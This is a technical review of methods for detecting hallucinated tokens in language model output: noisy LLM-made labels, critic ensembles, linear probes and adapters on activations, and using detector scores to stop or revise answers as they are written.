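$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 entities are wrong. With Obeso and colleagues' rates, the system labels about 81 of the wrong entities and 142 of the correct ones as "false", so only 36% of the "false" labels are right. The "true" labels are much more reliable, since only about 19 of the 777 entities that receive them are wrong. These results depend heavily on the assumed 10% error rate.

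Other assumptions about how common errors are give very different results:

| Share of entities that are wrong | Share of flagged entities that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 2% | 9% |
| 5% | 21% |
| 10% | 36% |
| 15% | 47% |
| 30% | 69% |

Most flags are correct only if at least 16% of entities are wrong. The answers that Obeso and colleagues collected may well have an error rate that high, because they asked fairly small models for many specific details. Such a rate is much less likely in an encyclopedia or a textbook.

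The calculation also assumes the false positive rate applies to every correct entity, although Obeso and colleagues measured it only on those Claude marked. If Claude missed correct entities as often as it missed planted errors, it would raise fewer false alarms, and precision at a 10% error rate would be 41% instead of 36%.

An agreement rate of 84% is compatible with such a low precision. If 10% of the marked entities are wrong, and Claude correctly labels all of those and 84.2% of the rest, it is right about 86% of the time. Most of that agreement comes from correct entities that are easy to confirm. A check of 50 randomly chosen spans would include only about five real errors, too few to reliably measure how well the system handles them. To estimate precision directly, researchers would have to check a large sample of flagged spans.

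Noisy labels also distort the measured performance of any detector tested against them. Suppose a perfect detector gives every real error a high score and every correct entity the same low score. Among 1,000 marked entities at a 10% error rate, 242 would be labeled false, including the 100 real errors. AUC compares entities labeled false with entities labeled correct. The detector would rank the 100 real errors above any correct entity, but the other 142 would tie with the correct entities, and each tie counts as half. Its measured AUC would be only 0.71. To do better against these labels, a detector would have to predict the annotator's mistakes as well as the facts. The perfect detector's measured AUC would rise with the error rate, reaching about 0.87 if 30% of entities were wrong.

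### Combining several annotators

Combining labels from several models is one way to reduce noise. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang et al., 2026) describes TokenHD, a system that does this for mathematical solutions. The errors it labels are wrong steps and results rather than false statements about the world, so its accuracy may not carry over to names and dates, but the method of combining labels would work for either.

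GPT-4o-mini wrote two solutions to each problem. Four other models, which Min and colleagues call critics, then read each solution and copied out the fragments they classified as wrong. The critics were DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, QwQ-32B, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, chosen partly because stronger models would have cost too much to run on tens of thousands of solutions.

Critics often miscopied fragments of the solution, usually by changing the format of a formula or a paragraph break. On average, 64% of their fragments matched the solution exactly, ranging from 27% for the DeepSeek model to 96% for GPT-4.1. Min and colleagues had o4-mini compare each mismatched fragment with the solution and restore the original wording, whereas Obeso and colleagues' method discards spans that don't match. A program checked whether the restored fragment appeared in the solution and, if it didn't, sent it back to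 o4-mini, for up to three rounds in all. This process raised the share of matching fragments to 98%.

A token gets a 1 from a critic if it overlaps a fragment the critic marked, and a 0 otherwise. Because a critic can give different answers each time it runs, Min and colleagues ran each one several times and averaged the scores for each token. If a critic marks a token in three of four runs, its score for that token is 0.75.

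The simplest way to combine the critics is to average their scores again, but then a weak critic counts as much as a strong one. TokenHD instead learns a weight $w_k$ for each critic $k$, using a small set of solutions that already have reference labels. It chooses the weights that minimize

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(s_i - \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\bar a_i^{(k)}\Big)^2\right], \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k = 1$$

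where $n$ is the number of tokens in a solution, $s_i$ is the reference score for token $i$, $\bar a_i^{(k)}$ is critic $k$'s average score for it, and $K$ is the number of critics. The expectation averages over the solutions in the set. The final label for a token is the weighted sum $\sum_k w_k \bar a_i^{(k)}$.

If the strongest of four critics always marks wrong numbers and the other three never do, equal weights give a wrong number a score of 0.25. This is below a threshold of 0.5, so the labels miss the error. If the strongest critic has a learned weight of 0.7, the score is 0.7 and the labels include the error. However, that critic's false alarms also pass the threshold.

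Min and colleagues compared the combined labels with reference labels on solutions that contain errors. They used F1, a number between precision and recall that is high only when both are high (here on a scale of 0 to 100):

| Critics | F1, equal weights | F1, learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 60.2 | 78.2 |
| QwQ-32B, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini | 66.8 | 78.8 |
| GPT-4.1 and o4-mini | 70.0 | 78.8 |

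When all critics have equal weight, adding each weaker critic makes the labels worse. Learned weights prevent this, but two critics do as well as four, so the weaker ones don't improve the labels. The gain seems to come mostly from giving the better critics more weight. Still, a detector trained on the combined labels outperformed one trained on o4-mini's labels alone.

On correct solutions, the combined labels flagged about one token in 10,000. Obeso and colleagues' rate of 15.8% is for entities, not all tokens, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Mathematics is also easier to check, because a critic can usually verify a step from the text itself, while checking a birthplace requires outside evidence. The final answer provides a further check that biographies lack. If it is wrong and no critic has found an error, the critics must have missed one. Min and colleagues discarded such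 solutions, which keeps some false labels out of the data but also removes the errors that are hardest to find.

Min and colleagues produced the reference labels by averaging the marks of two stronger models, GPT-5 and o3. The learned weights are therefore higher for critics whose marks are closer to those labels. Human raters scored the labels from 1 to 5 on whether the marked text was really wrong and whether the marks covered the major errors. The average was 4.63 for mathematics and science and 4.55 for computer code. These scores are encouraging, but the raters judged existing marks with help from another language model. People who annotated the solutions from scratch might have found different errors.

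### Labelling a pretraining corpus

Trott's proposal would need labels on a useful share of a pretraining corpus, which is far larger than any of these datasets. Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-LMLM*, marked the facts in text on that scale, about 90 billion tokens from the web, but did not judge whether they were true. They needed to know which spans contained facts so that they could train a model to look facts up in a database instead of memorizing them.

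Marking that much text with a leading model would have cost too much, so Feldman and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro annotate only 60,000 documents, 15,000 from Wikipedia and 45,000 from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They then trained a small model on these examples to label each token as the start of a fact, inside one, or neither. This model labels tokens in place instead of copying out the text, so it can't introduce copying errors, and they didn't need the matching steps that Obeso and Min did. Another small model wrote a question for each span, such as "When was the Seneca Schoolhouse built?" Together with Wikipedia, the corpus yielded about 2.2 billion marked spans.

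Feldman and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 check 790 of the small models' annotations in 25 Wikipedia articles, and looked over several articles themselves. The annotations covered 97.4% of the facts (recall), and 89.1% of the annotations identified a real fact that hadn't already been marked (precision). When an annotation counted as correct only if its span, question and answer were all acceptable, precision fell to 76.1% and recall to 83.1%. The most common mistake was marking something that wasn't a fact. Wikipedia is tidier than most of the web, but these results suggest that *finding* factual claims across a large corpus is now practical.

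Judging whether a factual claim is true is much harder than finding the claim. A small model can learn to recognize claims from the way a sentence reads, but false claims read like true ones. It would mark the city in both "Marie Curie was born in Paris" and "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw". To tell which is true, an annotator needs search results or prior knowledge of the answer, and a small model stores relatively little factual information.

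Checking 2.2 billion spans by hand would take more than 18,000 years of full-time work, assuming one minute per span. Automated searches would cost $22 million at an assumed cent per span. This corpus is small by current standards. SmolLM2-360M, a public model the same size as Feldman and colleagues' larger model, was trained on about 40 times as much text.

Checking each distinct fact once would take less work than checking every span. If ten documents give Marie Curie's birthplace, one search could label all ten. The questions in *Co-LMLM* might help group such spans, although Feldman and colleagues wrote them for a different purpose. A program could group the spans that answer "Where was Marie Curie born?" and send the group to a checker only if the answers conflict. This method would save more work on well-known facts than on rare ones, and it would miss any falsehood that every document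 repeats.

Rating whole documents would require even fewer judgments, but a single rating doesn't show which parts are true and which are false. An average biography in HalluEntity has about 120 units, of which 18 are false. Labeling the whole biography "false" would be wrong for most of its units, while "true" would be wrong for those 18. "Mixed" would fit so many documents that a model would learn little from it.

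False alarms may be a greater obstacle than cost. If 2% of the 2.2 billion spans are wrong, again an assumption, a labeller with the same error rates as Obeso and colleagues' system would correctly flag about 35 million spans and wrongly flag about 340 million. Its false positive rate would have to fall from 15.8% to about 1.6% for even half of its flags to be correct.

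## How is a detector trained to score each token?

A detector can be a small addition to the model that writes the text, or a separate model that reads the finished answer. Obeso and colleagues built the first kind to detect wrong names, dates and other entities. Min and colleagues trained separate models to find mistakes in mathematical solutions. Both groups trained their detectors on labels from other language models.

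### Why a model's activations might reveal errors

Each layer of a language model computes a new list of numbers for every token, called an activation or hidden state. In Llama 3.1 8B, each list has 4,096 numbers. The last layer's list determines the probabilities for the next token, but the lists can contain information that doesn't show in those probabilities. For example, a model that has learned Marie Curie's birthplace and one that hasn't might both give a city high probability, even though they computed it differently. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to recognize such differences from the activations.

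Obeso and colleagues cite some evidence of a mechanism that a probe could use. The research they cite found directions in activation space that correspond to whether a model knows an entity. These directions also influence whether the model tries to answer a question or declines.

Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested two ways for a model to assess itself. For P(True), the model writes an answer and then judges whether it is true; the score is the probability it assigns to "true". For P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", they trained the model to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly.

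Azaria and Mitchell's SAPLMA (2023) is a classifier that reads activations directly. *MultiHaluDet* (2026), which uses SAPLMA as a baseline, describes it as learning from labeled statements and reading the hidden state at the last token. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) credits Burns and colleagues with showing that simple probes can find truth signals without labels.

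These methods give a single score to a whole answer or statement. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad et al., 2025) found that the signal is concentrated in particular tokens, especially those that state the answer. In "Marie Curie was born in Paris", the activation at "Paris" should therefore be more useful than the one at "Marie". CH-Wang et al. (2024) had already trained probes to flag spans as a model writes, but these detected contradictions with a supplied document rather than false claims about the world.

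Probes are almost perfect on very simple facts. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) uses pairs of answers that differ in one word, such as "Paris" and "Berlin" for the capital of France, and reports an AUC of at least 0.998. Long answers are much harder because they mix many correct and incorrect details about less familiar subjects.

### A linear probe on a late layer

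Obeso and colleagues' simplest detector computes the probability that token $i$ is part of a wrong entity as

$$p_i = \sigma\big(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h}_i^{(\ell)} + b\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $\mathbf{h}_i^{(\ell)}$ is the token's activation at layer $\ell$, $\mathbf{w}$ is a list of weights of the same length and $b$ is a single number. The function $\sigma$ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$, which amount to 4,097 numbers for Llama 3.1 8B. The language model itself stays the same.

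The probe reads the activation at a layer about 95% of the way through the model, which is layer 76 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. The model computes this activation anyway, so scoring a token adds almost no computation, and the score is available as soon as the model has processed the token. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports that a similar calculation takes under half a millisecond, although its probe reads an average over all the tokens of a response.

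Other layers may work nearly as well. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* reports that the AUC for detecting reasoning errors by Llama 3.1 8B rose only from 0.83 at layer 2 to 0.88 at layer 18. The increase was similarly small for two other models. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) also found the signal in a continuous band of layers.

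### Training when only part of a span is wrong

The usual loss for a yes-or-no classifier is binary cross-entropy:

$$\text{BCE}(y,p) = -y\ln p-(1-y)\ln(1-p)$$

where $y$ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The loss is small when $p$ is close to $y$ and grows quickly when the detector is confidently wrong.

Applying this loss to every token causes a problem when the annotated span is longer than the error. For example, a model might split the span "born in 2002" into "born", "in", "20" and "02", of which only "02" is wrong. A good probe might score these tokens 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. Since all four have the label 1, their losses are 2.30, 2.30, 1.61 and 0.11. Nearly all of the total comes from the three correct tokens, so training would raise the scores of "born" and "in", which are just as common in correct spans.

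Obeso and colleagues therefore add a *span-max* loss, which compares only the highest score in the span with the label. For "born in 2002" it is 0.11, because "02" already has a high score. If the span were correct, the loss would be 2.30, and training would lower the score of "02". A wrong span therefore needs at least one high score, while a correct span needs low scores throughout. The complete loss is

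$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{probe}} = (1-\omega)\sum_{i\in T} w_i\,\text{BCE}(y_i,p_i)\;+\;\omega\sum_{s\in S}\text{BCE}\Big(y_s,\max_{i\in s}p_i\Big)$$

where $T$ contains all the tokens and $S$ all the annotated spans. Each token in a span has the span's label $y_s$, and tokens outside the spans have the label 0. The weight $w_i$ is 10 inside a span and 1 outside. Without this weighting, the many easy tokens between entities would dominate the loss.

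During training, $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1. At first the probe's scores are nearly arbitrary, so the highest score in a span could be on any token, and training on all of them is more useful. Later, the span-max loss focuses training on the most informative token in each span. When $\omega$ reaches 1, the first sum is zero, and tokens outside the annotated spans no longer affect training.

The evaluation also ignores those tokens. Obeso and colleagues give each annotated entity the highest score among its tokens and measure how well these scores separate wrong entities from correct ones. Their false positive rate therefore leaves out false alarms on the words between entities, and new text would not come with annotated spans to show where the entities are. *Features as Rewards* (2026) describes a later design with two probes. One predicts whether a token belongs to the same entity as the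 token before it, and the other scores each entity as a whole.

### Adapters and their side effects

A linear probe can use only information that is already easy to read from the activations. To make more available, Obeso and colleagues also trained low-rank adapters, known as LoRA, in all the layers before the probe. An adapter leaves a layer's weight matrix $W$ unchanged but adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

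$$W' = W + BA$$

For example, if $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns and the adapter has rank 16, $A$ and $B$ together contain about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in $W$. Training adjusts the adapters and the probe together to make errors easier to detect.

These layers also produce the model's text, so adapters that help the probe can make the writing worse. Obeso and colleagues recommend adding a penalty for changes to the model's output:

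$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{probe}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{v}\pi_\theta(v\mid i)\,\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(v\mid i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v\mid i)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}(v\mid i)$ is the original model's probability for token $v$ at position $i$, and $\pi_\theta(v\mid i)$ is the probability with the adapters. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. If the original model gives Warsaw 70% and Paris 30%, and the adapters change this to 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.12.

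Obeso and colleagues measured the side effects on Llama 3.1 8B. They had GPT-4.1 compare its answers with the original model's and tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects:

| Detector | KL divergence | Win rate against original | MMLU | AUC on long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0 | 50.0% | 70.9% | 0.854 |
| Adapters, no penalty | 0.105 | 35.9% | 63.4% | 0.894 |
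| Adapters, weak language-modeling penalty | 0.050 | 34.4% | 67.4% | 0.894 |
| Adapters, KL penalty ($\lambda = 0.5$) | 0.005 | 52.8% | 71.2% | 0.890 |

With the KL penalty, the average change is about as small as raising the probability of "Warsaw" from 70% to 74%. The detector keeps nearly all of its advantage over the linear probe, and the model's answers don't get worse.

However, most of the study's adapter results use the weak language-modeling penalty, which trains the model to keep predicting text but doesn't directly compare it with the original model. This setting clearly damaged the 8B model's writing. A developer could avoid the damage by generating text with the original model and running the adapters in a second copy that only reads it, but the text would then have to pass through two models.

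### Comparison with measures of uncertainty

A detector that needs labels should outperform simpler measures of the model's uncertainty. *Perplexity* for a single token is $1/p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token it wrote. If it gave "Paris" a probability of 25%, the perplexity is 4. *Entropy* measures how widely the probabilities are spread over all possible next tokens:

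$$H_i = -\sum_v p(v)\ln p(v)$$

Neither measure separates uncertainty about facts from uncertainty about wording. A model might continue "Marie Curie was born in" with "Warsaw", "Poland" or "1867". Its entropy could be high even though all three are correct.

*Semantic entropy* is meant to fix this by comparing meanings. For each entity in a long answer, Obeso and colleagues had the model write ten continuations from just before the entity, used GPT-4.1 to group those with the same meaning, and computed the entropy over the groups. If six continuations gave Warsaw and four gave Paris, the entropy would be 0.67. It would be zero if all ten gave Paris, so the method misses errors that the model makes consistently. A continuation that gives the city and one that gives the year would still fall into different groups, although both could be true.

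Obeso and colleagues trained the detectors for their two main models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, on about 25,000 annotated answers. The training data contained long answers and short quiz answers, but no medical answers from HealthBench and no solutions from MATH, a set of mathematical problems. The AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B were:

| Method | Long answers (LongFact) | Medical answers (HealthBench) | Quiz answers (TriviaQA) | Solutions (MATH) |
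|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The probes had a large advantage on long answers, including those from HealthBench, though some training questions also covered medicine. Performance was similar across people, dates, organizations and other entity types. With adapters, probes for three other models reached AUCs of 0.87 to 0.89 on LongFact after training on only 2,000 annotated answers per model.

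The advantage is less consistent on short answers and mathematics. On quiz answers from Llama 3.1 8B, plain entropy had an AUC of 0.94 and the linear probe had 0.92. Semantic entropy also narrowly beat the linear probe on that model's mathematical solutions. Uncertainty is probably more informative in a quiz answer because there are fewer ways to continue it correctly. The quiz test may also be unusually easy, since Obeso and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly in all five attempts or wrongly in all five.

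Even the best detector misses many errors. At a 10% false positive rate, the probe with adapters finds 72% of the wrong entities in Llama 3.3 70B's long answers, compared with 65% for the linear probe and 39% for semantic entropy. In a text with 1,000 entities, 100 of them wrong, the probe with adapters would flag about 72 errors and 90 correct entities. Obeso and colleagues do not consider this reliable enough for high-stakes use.

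Noise in the test labels makes the AUC of 0.90 harder to interpret. If the annotator made the same kinds of mistakes here as on planted errors, about 40% of the marked entities would have to be wrong for even a perfect detector to reach 0.90. Errors may be that common in these answers, or the annotator may have mistakenly flagged fewer correct entities here. The probe may also have learned to predict some of the annotator's mistakes.

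Obeso and colleagues also tried an approach similar to P(True), asking the model whether a given sentence from its answer contained a hallucination. The AUC was 0.81 to 0.89 on quiz answers but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers. Training the model with adapters to answer this question barely helped. Adapters alone therefore don't explain the probe's advantage, although the researchers acknowledge that a better prompt or training procedure might narrow the gap.

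### Transfer to other answers and models

The result on MATH is surprising because the probes learned from wrong names and dates, which mathematical solutions don't contain. Obeso and colleagues scored each solution by its highest-scoring token and checked whether the final answer was right. They suggest that the probes learned a broader signal of correctness. The scores help sort correct solutions from incorrect ones, but the test doesn't show that the highest-scoring token is where the mistake occurs. Adapters didn't clearly help on MATH. At a 10% false positive rate, they found 65% of the wrong solutions from Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 69% for the linear probe.

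Linear probes transfer better from long answers to short quiz answers than the other way around. On quiz answers, probes trained only on long answers came within 0.05 AUC of those trained on quiz answers. On long answers, probes trained only on quiz answers remained about 0.10 behind those trained on long answers, even with more training examples. This is inconvenient because quiz answers are much cheaper to label. Each quiz answer contains only one claim, so the training data has no examples of a wrong detail among correct ones.

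A detector attached to one model can also check text generated by another. The detecting model processes the text as if it were its own output, and the probe scores the resulting activations. Across five models, AUC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when each detector checked its own model's text. The detectors therefore don't depend entirely on activations specific to the model that generated the error. Larger models made better detectors, perhaps because they had learned more facts, although their adapters also had more parameters. Text from larger models was harder to check, possibly because it contained correct facts that the detecting model hadn't learned.

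Training answers also transfer between models. A detector for Mistral Small 24B performed about equally well whether it trained on that model's own answers or on those of Llama 3.1 8B. Developers can therefore reuse an expensive set of annotations. Each model still needs its own probe, because the weights $\mathbf{w}$ apply to one model's activations and the length of the activation list differs between models.

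### TokenHD's separate detector

A probe requires access to the activations of a model that reads the text. Min and colleagues instead trained whole language models as detectors, starting from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Their detector, TokenHD, reads a problem and its solution and outputs a score for every token without writing an explanation. It needs only the text, so it can check solutions from closed models such as GPT-4o-mini. The training set had about 49,000 solutions, most of which contained errors. The critics' combined labels ranged from 0 to 1.

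Wrong tokens are rare even in these solutions, so Min and colleagues weighted the loss:

$$\ell_i = -\Big[w_{+}\,\bar a_i\log\hat s_i + w_{-}\,(1-\bar a_i)\log(1-\hat s_i)\Big]$$

where $\hat s_i$ is the detector's score for token $i$ and $\bar a_i$ is its label. The weight $w_+$ is the share of tokens with labels at or below a threshold, and $w_-$ is the share above it. Suppose that 50 tokens in a 1,000-token solution are clearly wrong. Then $w_+$ is 0.95 and $w_-$ is 0.05, so each wrong token counts 19 times as much as a correct one. The 50 wrong tokens together have the same weight as the 950 correct ones. This weighting improved detection on all four mathematical tests.

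If training computes the weights separately for each solution, as the formula is written, then $w_-$ and all the labels are zero for a solution with no errors, so the loss is zero whatever scores the detector gives. The detector would then learn nothing about avoiding false alarms from entirely correct solutions.

Min and colleagues compared TokenHD with QwQ-32B, a much larger model and one of the critics. Each cell below gives F1 on solutions with errors, followed by the percentage of tokens in correct solutions left unflagged:

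| Test | QwQ-32B | TokenHD-0.6B | TokenHD-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-500 | 55.1 / 99.8 | 63.6 / 94.8 | 64.6 / 98.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 50.6 / 100 | 61.4 / 90.1 | 63.6 / 98.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 56.2 / 99.3 | 64.3 / 89.3 | 68.9 / 95.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 52.5 / 99.6 | 65.0 / 93.2 | 68.5 / 97.6 |

The 0.6B detector's F1 for marking errors is 8 to 12 points higher than QwQ-32B's. Training accounts for this, since the same model scored below 10 on all four tests beforehand. But the detector also raises many more false alarms on correct solutions. In a correct 500-token solution from AIME 2025, it would flag about 53 tokens on average, compared with about 3 for QwQ-32B. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but might also lower F1, so the table doesn't show which system is better at the same false alarm rate.

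The 8B detector has about 13 times as many parameters as the 0.6B one, but its F1 is only 1 to 5 points higher. Min and colleagues say that performance improves consistently with size, but the 1.7B detector does worse than the 0.6B one on AIME 2024. Size helps more with false alarms, as the share of correct text flagged falls from 5–11% to 1–4%. Adding training data has diminishing returns after about half of the set.

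All these scores measure agreement with reference labels from GPT-5 and o3, both OpenAI models. The critic o4-mini, also from OpenAI, has a higher F1 than the 8B detector on every test in the table. It may be better at finding errors, but it may also tend to flag the same errors as the reference models and mark their boundaries in the same places.

Measured by AUC, however, the 8B detector outperforms o4-mini, scoring 0.87 to 0.90 against 0.79 to 0.85. Much of this reversal may come from the form of the scores. O4-mini either flags a token or doesn't, so an error it misses ties with every correct token it leaves unflagged. TokenHD's graded scores can still rank such an error above most correct tokens. The AUC also covers only solutions that contain errors, so it ignores false alarms on fully correct ones.

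Min and colleagues also compared TokenHD-8B with process reward models, which judge each step of a solution. The largest one tested, with 72 billion parameters, had an F1 of 35 on Math-500, against 65 for TokenHD-8B. Because Min and colleagues gave every token in a step the same score, a model that found the faulty step would still lose precision on the harmless tokens in it. The result supports token-level training for locating errors precisely, but it doesn't show that process reward models are worse at finding faulty steps.

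TokenHD transfers well to some new material. Without further training, the 8B detector had an F1 of 64 to 66 on science and finance questions, about the same as on Math-500. On two sets of programming problems, it scored only 49 and 41, but adding programming examples to the training data raised these scores to 74 and 70.

On Math-500, the detector's F1 was 41 for solutions by Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared with 65 for solutions by GPT-4o-mini. Training on a mixture that included Gemini's solutions raised the F1 for Gemini only to 42. This gap between models looks much larger than the small AUC losses that Obeso and colleagues found, but F1 can fall further than AUC even if the detector ranks tokens almost as well, because F1 also depends on the threshold and on how common errors are.

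### Do more complex probes work better?

Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, argue that linear probes miss complicated patterns in activations. They instead used a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network that can combine activations in nonlinear ways. They trained it for Qwen2.5 7B on annotations like those Obeso and colleagues produced. Their loss puts more weight on tokens that are hard for the probe to score, and includes one term for whole spans and another that keeps high scores rare.

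They report AUCs of 0.95 for the MLP and 0.90 for a linear probe on LongFact, and 0.92 and 0.83 on TriviaQA. On HealthBench the linear probe was slightly better. At a 10% false positive rate, the linear probe's recall was 69% on LongFact and the MLP's was 70%, but on TriviaQA the linear probe's was 17% and the MLP's was 69%. The large difference on TriviaQA may be due more to a weak linear probe than to the MLP, since Obeso and colleagues' linear probes found at least 76% of the errors in quiz answers.

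Several inconsistencies make these results hard to trust. AUC and accuracy are identical to four decimal places in all eight rows for probes. They are different quantities, so at least one column is almost certainly wrong. If the numbers are accuracies, they may mostly reflect how many tokens are correct. Entropy and perplexity have AUCs of about 0.30 on TriviaQA, far below chance, whereas Obeso and colleagues measured 0.81 to 0.94. Reversing the ranking would turn an AUC of 0.30 into 0.70, which suggests a mistake in the scores or labels.

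The training description is puzzling too. Liang and Wang say that they froze the language model, but their loss includes a KL penalty for changes to the model's output. A frozen model's output can't change, so the penalty should always be zero, but they report that removing it lowered AUC by 0.02. Their method for choosing a layer also selected layer 29 for Qwen2.5 7B, which has only 28 layers unless the input embeddings count as one.

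Later experiments give little support to the claim that probes need to be nonlinear. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* compared linear and MLP versions of SAPLMA in 12 settings, and their AUCs never differed by more than 0.01. Lee and colleagues tested logistic regression, the kind of linear classifier that Obeso and colleagues used, against twelve designs that were more complicated. None clearly beat logistic regression's AUC of 0.952.

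Lee and colleagues explain this with what they call a mean shift. If $\boldsymbol\mu_1$ is the average activation for wrong examples and $\boldsymbol\mu_0$ the average for correct ones, most of the signal lies in one direction:

$$\mathbf{d} = \boldsymbol\mu_1 - \boldsymbol\mu_0$$

Removing this direction from the activations reduced detection to chance. A linear probe can already measure how far an activation lies along $\mathbf{d}$, so a more complicated classifier can add little. The claim covers only controlled pairs of examples, and the tests used only models of about 7 billion parameters, so it may not hold for single tokens in long answers. *PARALLAX* (2026) and *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) also examine whether detectors rely on accidental features of the data.

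*Grounding Probes* gives another reason to prefer a linear probe. A linear probe can recover only what the activations already represent in a simple form, whereas a multilayer probe may compute part of the answer itself. This matters more if the aim is to learn what the language model represents than if it is only to catch errors.

Changing the activations seems to help more than making the probe more complicated. Obeso and colleagues' detector does this with adapters. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) describes a lighter method that inserts a few trainable vectors into the model's input, for example ten at the beginning, and reads the activations at a layer 60% of the way through the model. With tuned settings, it outperformed a linear probe in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. In the ninth, Qwen3 0.6B on medical exam questions, the improvement was too small to distinguish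 from chance.

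## What can a system do with the scores while it writes?

A detector that scores each token as the model writes lets a system react before the answer is complete. The system can stop and decline to answer, search for evidence, rewrite the passage, choose the next token differently or show the score to the reader. False alarms do some harm in every case, but losing a whole answer to a needless stop is worse for the reader than spending a few seconds on a needless highlight.

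### Stopping and declining to answer

Obeso and colleagues tested stopping, which they call selective answering, on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. Their program checks the probe's score after every token. As soon as a score exceeds a threshold $t$, the program halts the model and replaces its answer with a refusal such as "I don't know". At $t=1$ the program never intervenes, and lowering $t$ makes refusals more frequent.

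Without monitoring, Llama 3.3 70B attempted nearly 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. At a threshold of 0.5, all five models attempted far fewer questions but were right more often. The last column follows from the other two:

| Model | Questions attempted | Accuracy on those attempted | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.1% → 2.2% | 19.7% → 48.8% | 46% |
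| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.1% → 19.1% | 27.9% → 50.4% | 55% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 29.5% → 7.6% | 18.6% → 37.6% | 48% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 59.8% → 9.2% | 9.1% → 23.2% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.4% → 11.2% | 5.5% → 11.3% | 71% |

With the threshold, Llama 3.3 70B went from 212 right and 549 wrong answers per 1,000 questions to 96 right and 95 wrong, which is 55% fewer right answers and 83% fewer wrong ones. Obeso and colleagues estimate that a meaningful reduction in errors also removes about half of the correct answers, which they consider impractical where users expect a system to be both accurate and helpful.

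Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a refusal earns none and a wrong answer loses $c$ points. Llama 3.3 70B then scores $212-549c$ without monitoring and $96-95c$ with it, so monitoring is better when $c$ is above about 0.26. When $c$ is above about 1, refusing every question is better still, because the monitored model is wrong about as often as it is right.

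SimpleQA is also very hard for these models, so refusals withhold few correct answers. Suppose a model were right 90% of the time and the detector again stopped 83% of wrong answers and 55% of correct ones. Accuracy on the questions it answered would rise only to 96%, and the system would withhold 495 correct answers per 1,000 questions to prevent 83 wrong ones.

### Why long answers are harder

A short answer often contains only one entity that the detector could wrongly flag, but a long answer may contain dozens. If the false positive rate per entity is $f$ and false flags are independent, the probability that a fully correct answer with $n$ entities gets at least one is

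$$1-(1-f)^n$$

If a system stops whenever it flags an entity, and false positives are independent, a 10% false positive rate would stop 10% of correct answers with one entity, 41% with five, 65% with ten and 96% with thirty. To stop no more than 5% of correct thirty-entity answers, the rate would have to be about 0.17%. The best probe found 72% of the errors in long answers at a 10% rate, which is about sixty times higher.

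False flags probably aren't independent. They may cluster in answers about obscure people, for example, which would leave more of the other answers without any. In the extreme case, where either all the entities in an answer got false flags or none did, the system would stop only 10% of correct answers. But the stopping rule also applies to the words between entities, which the false positive rate doesn't cover.

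Long answers with no errors are rare anyway. If one entity in ten is wrong, again independently, only about 4% of thirty-entity answers are fully correct. A system that stopped at any flag would discard nearly every answer, including the 27 or so correct entities in a typical one.

### Searching, resampling and rewriting

A system wastes less if it responds only to the flagged passage. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) reviews 116 works on correcting a trained model's output as it runs. Some of the systems draft the next sentence and, if the draft contains low-confidence tokens, search for evidence and rewrite the sentence. A false alarm makes them search unnecessarily, but they can still answer. Waiting for a complete draft gives the search more text to use, but the draft also contains more unsupported assumptions.

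Searching can supply facts that the model never learned, but a mistake in the draft can misdirect the search. Suppose a user asks where Pierre Curie's brother taught. If the draft misidentifies the brother, later searches may return accurate pages about the wrong man, and those pages will then support a wrong answer.

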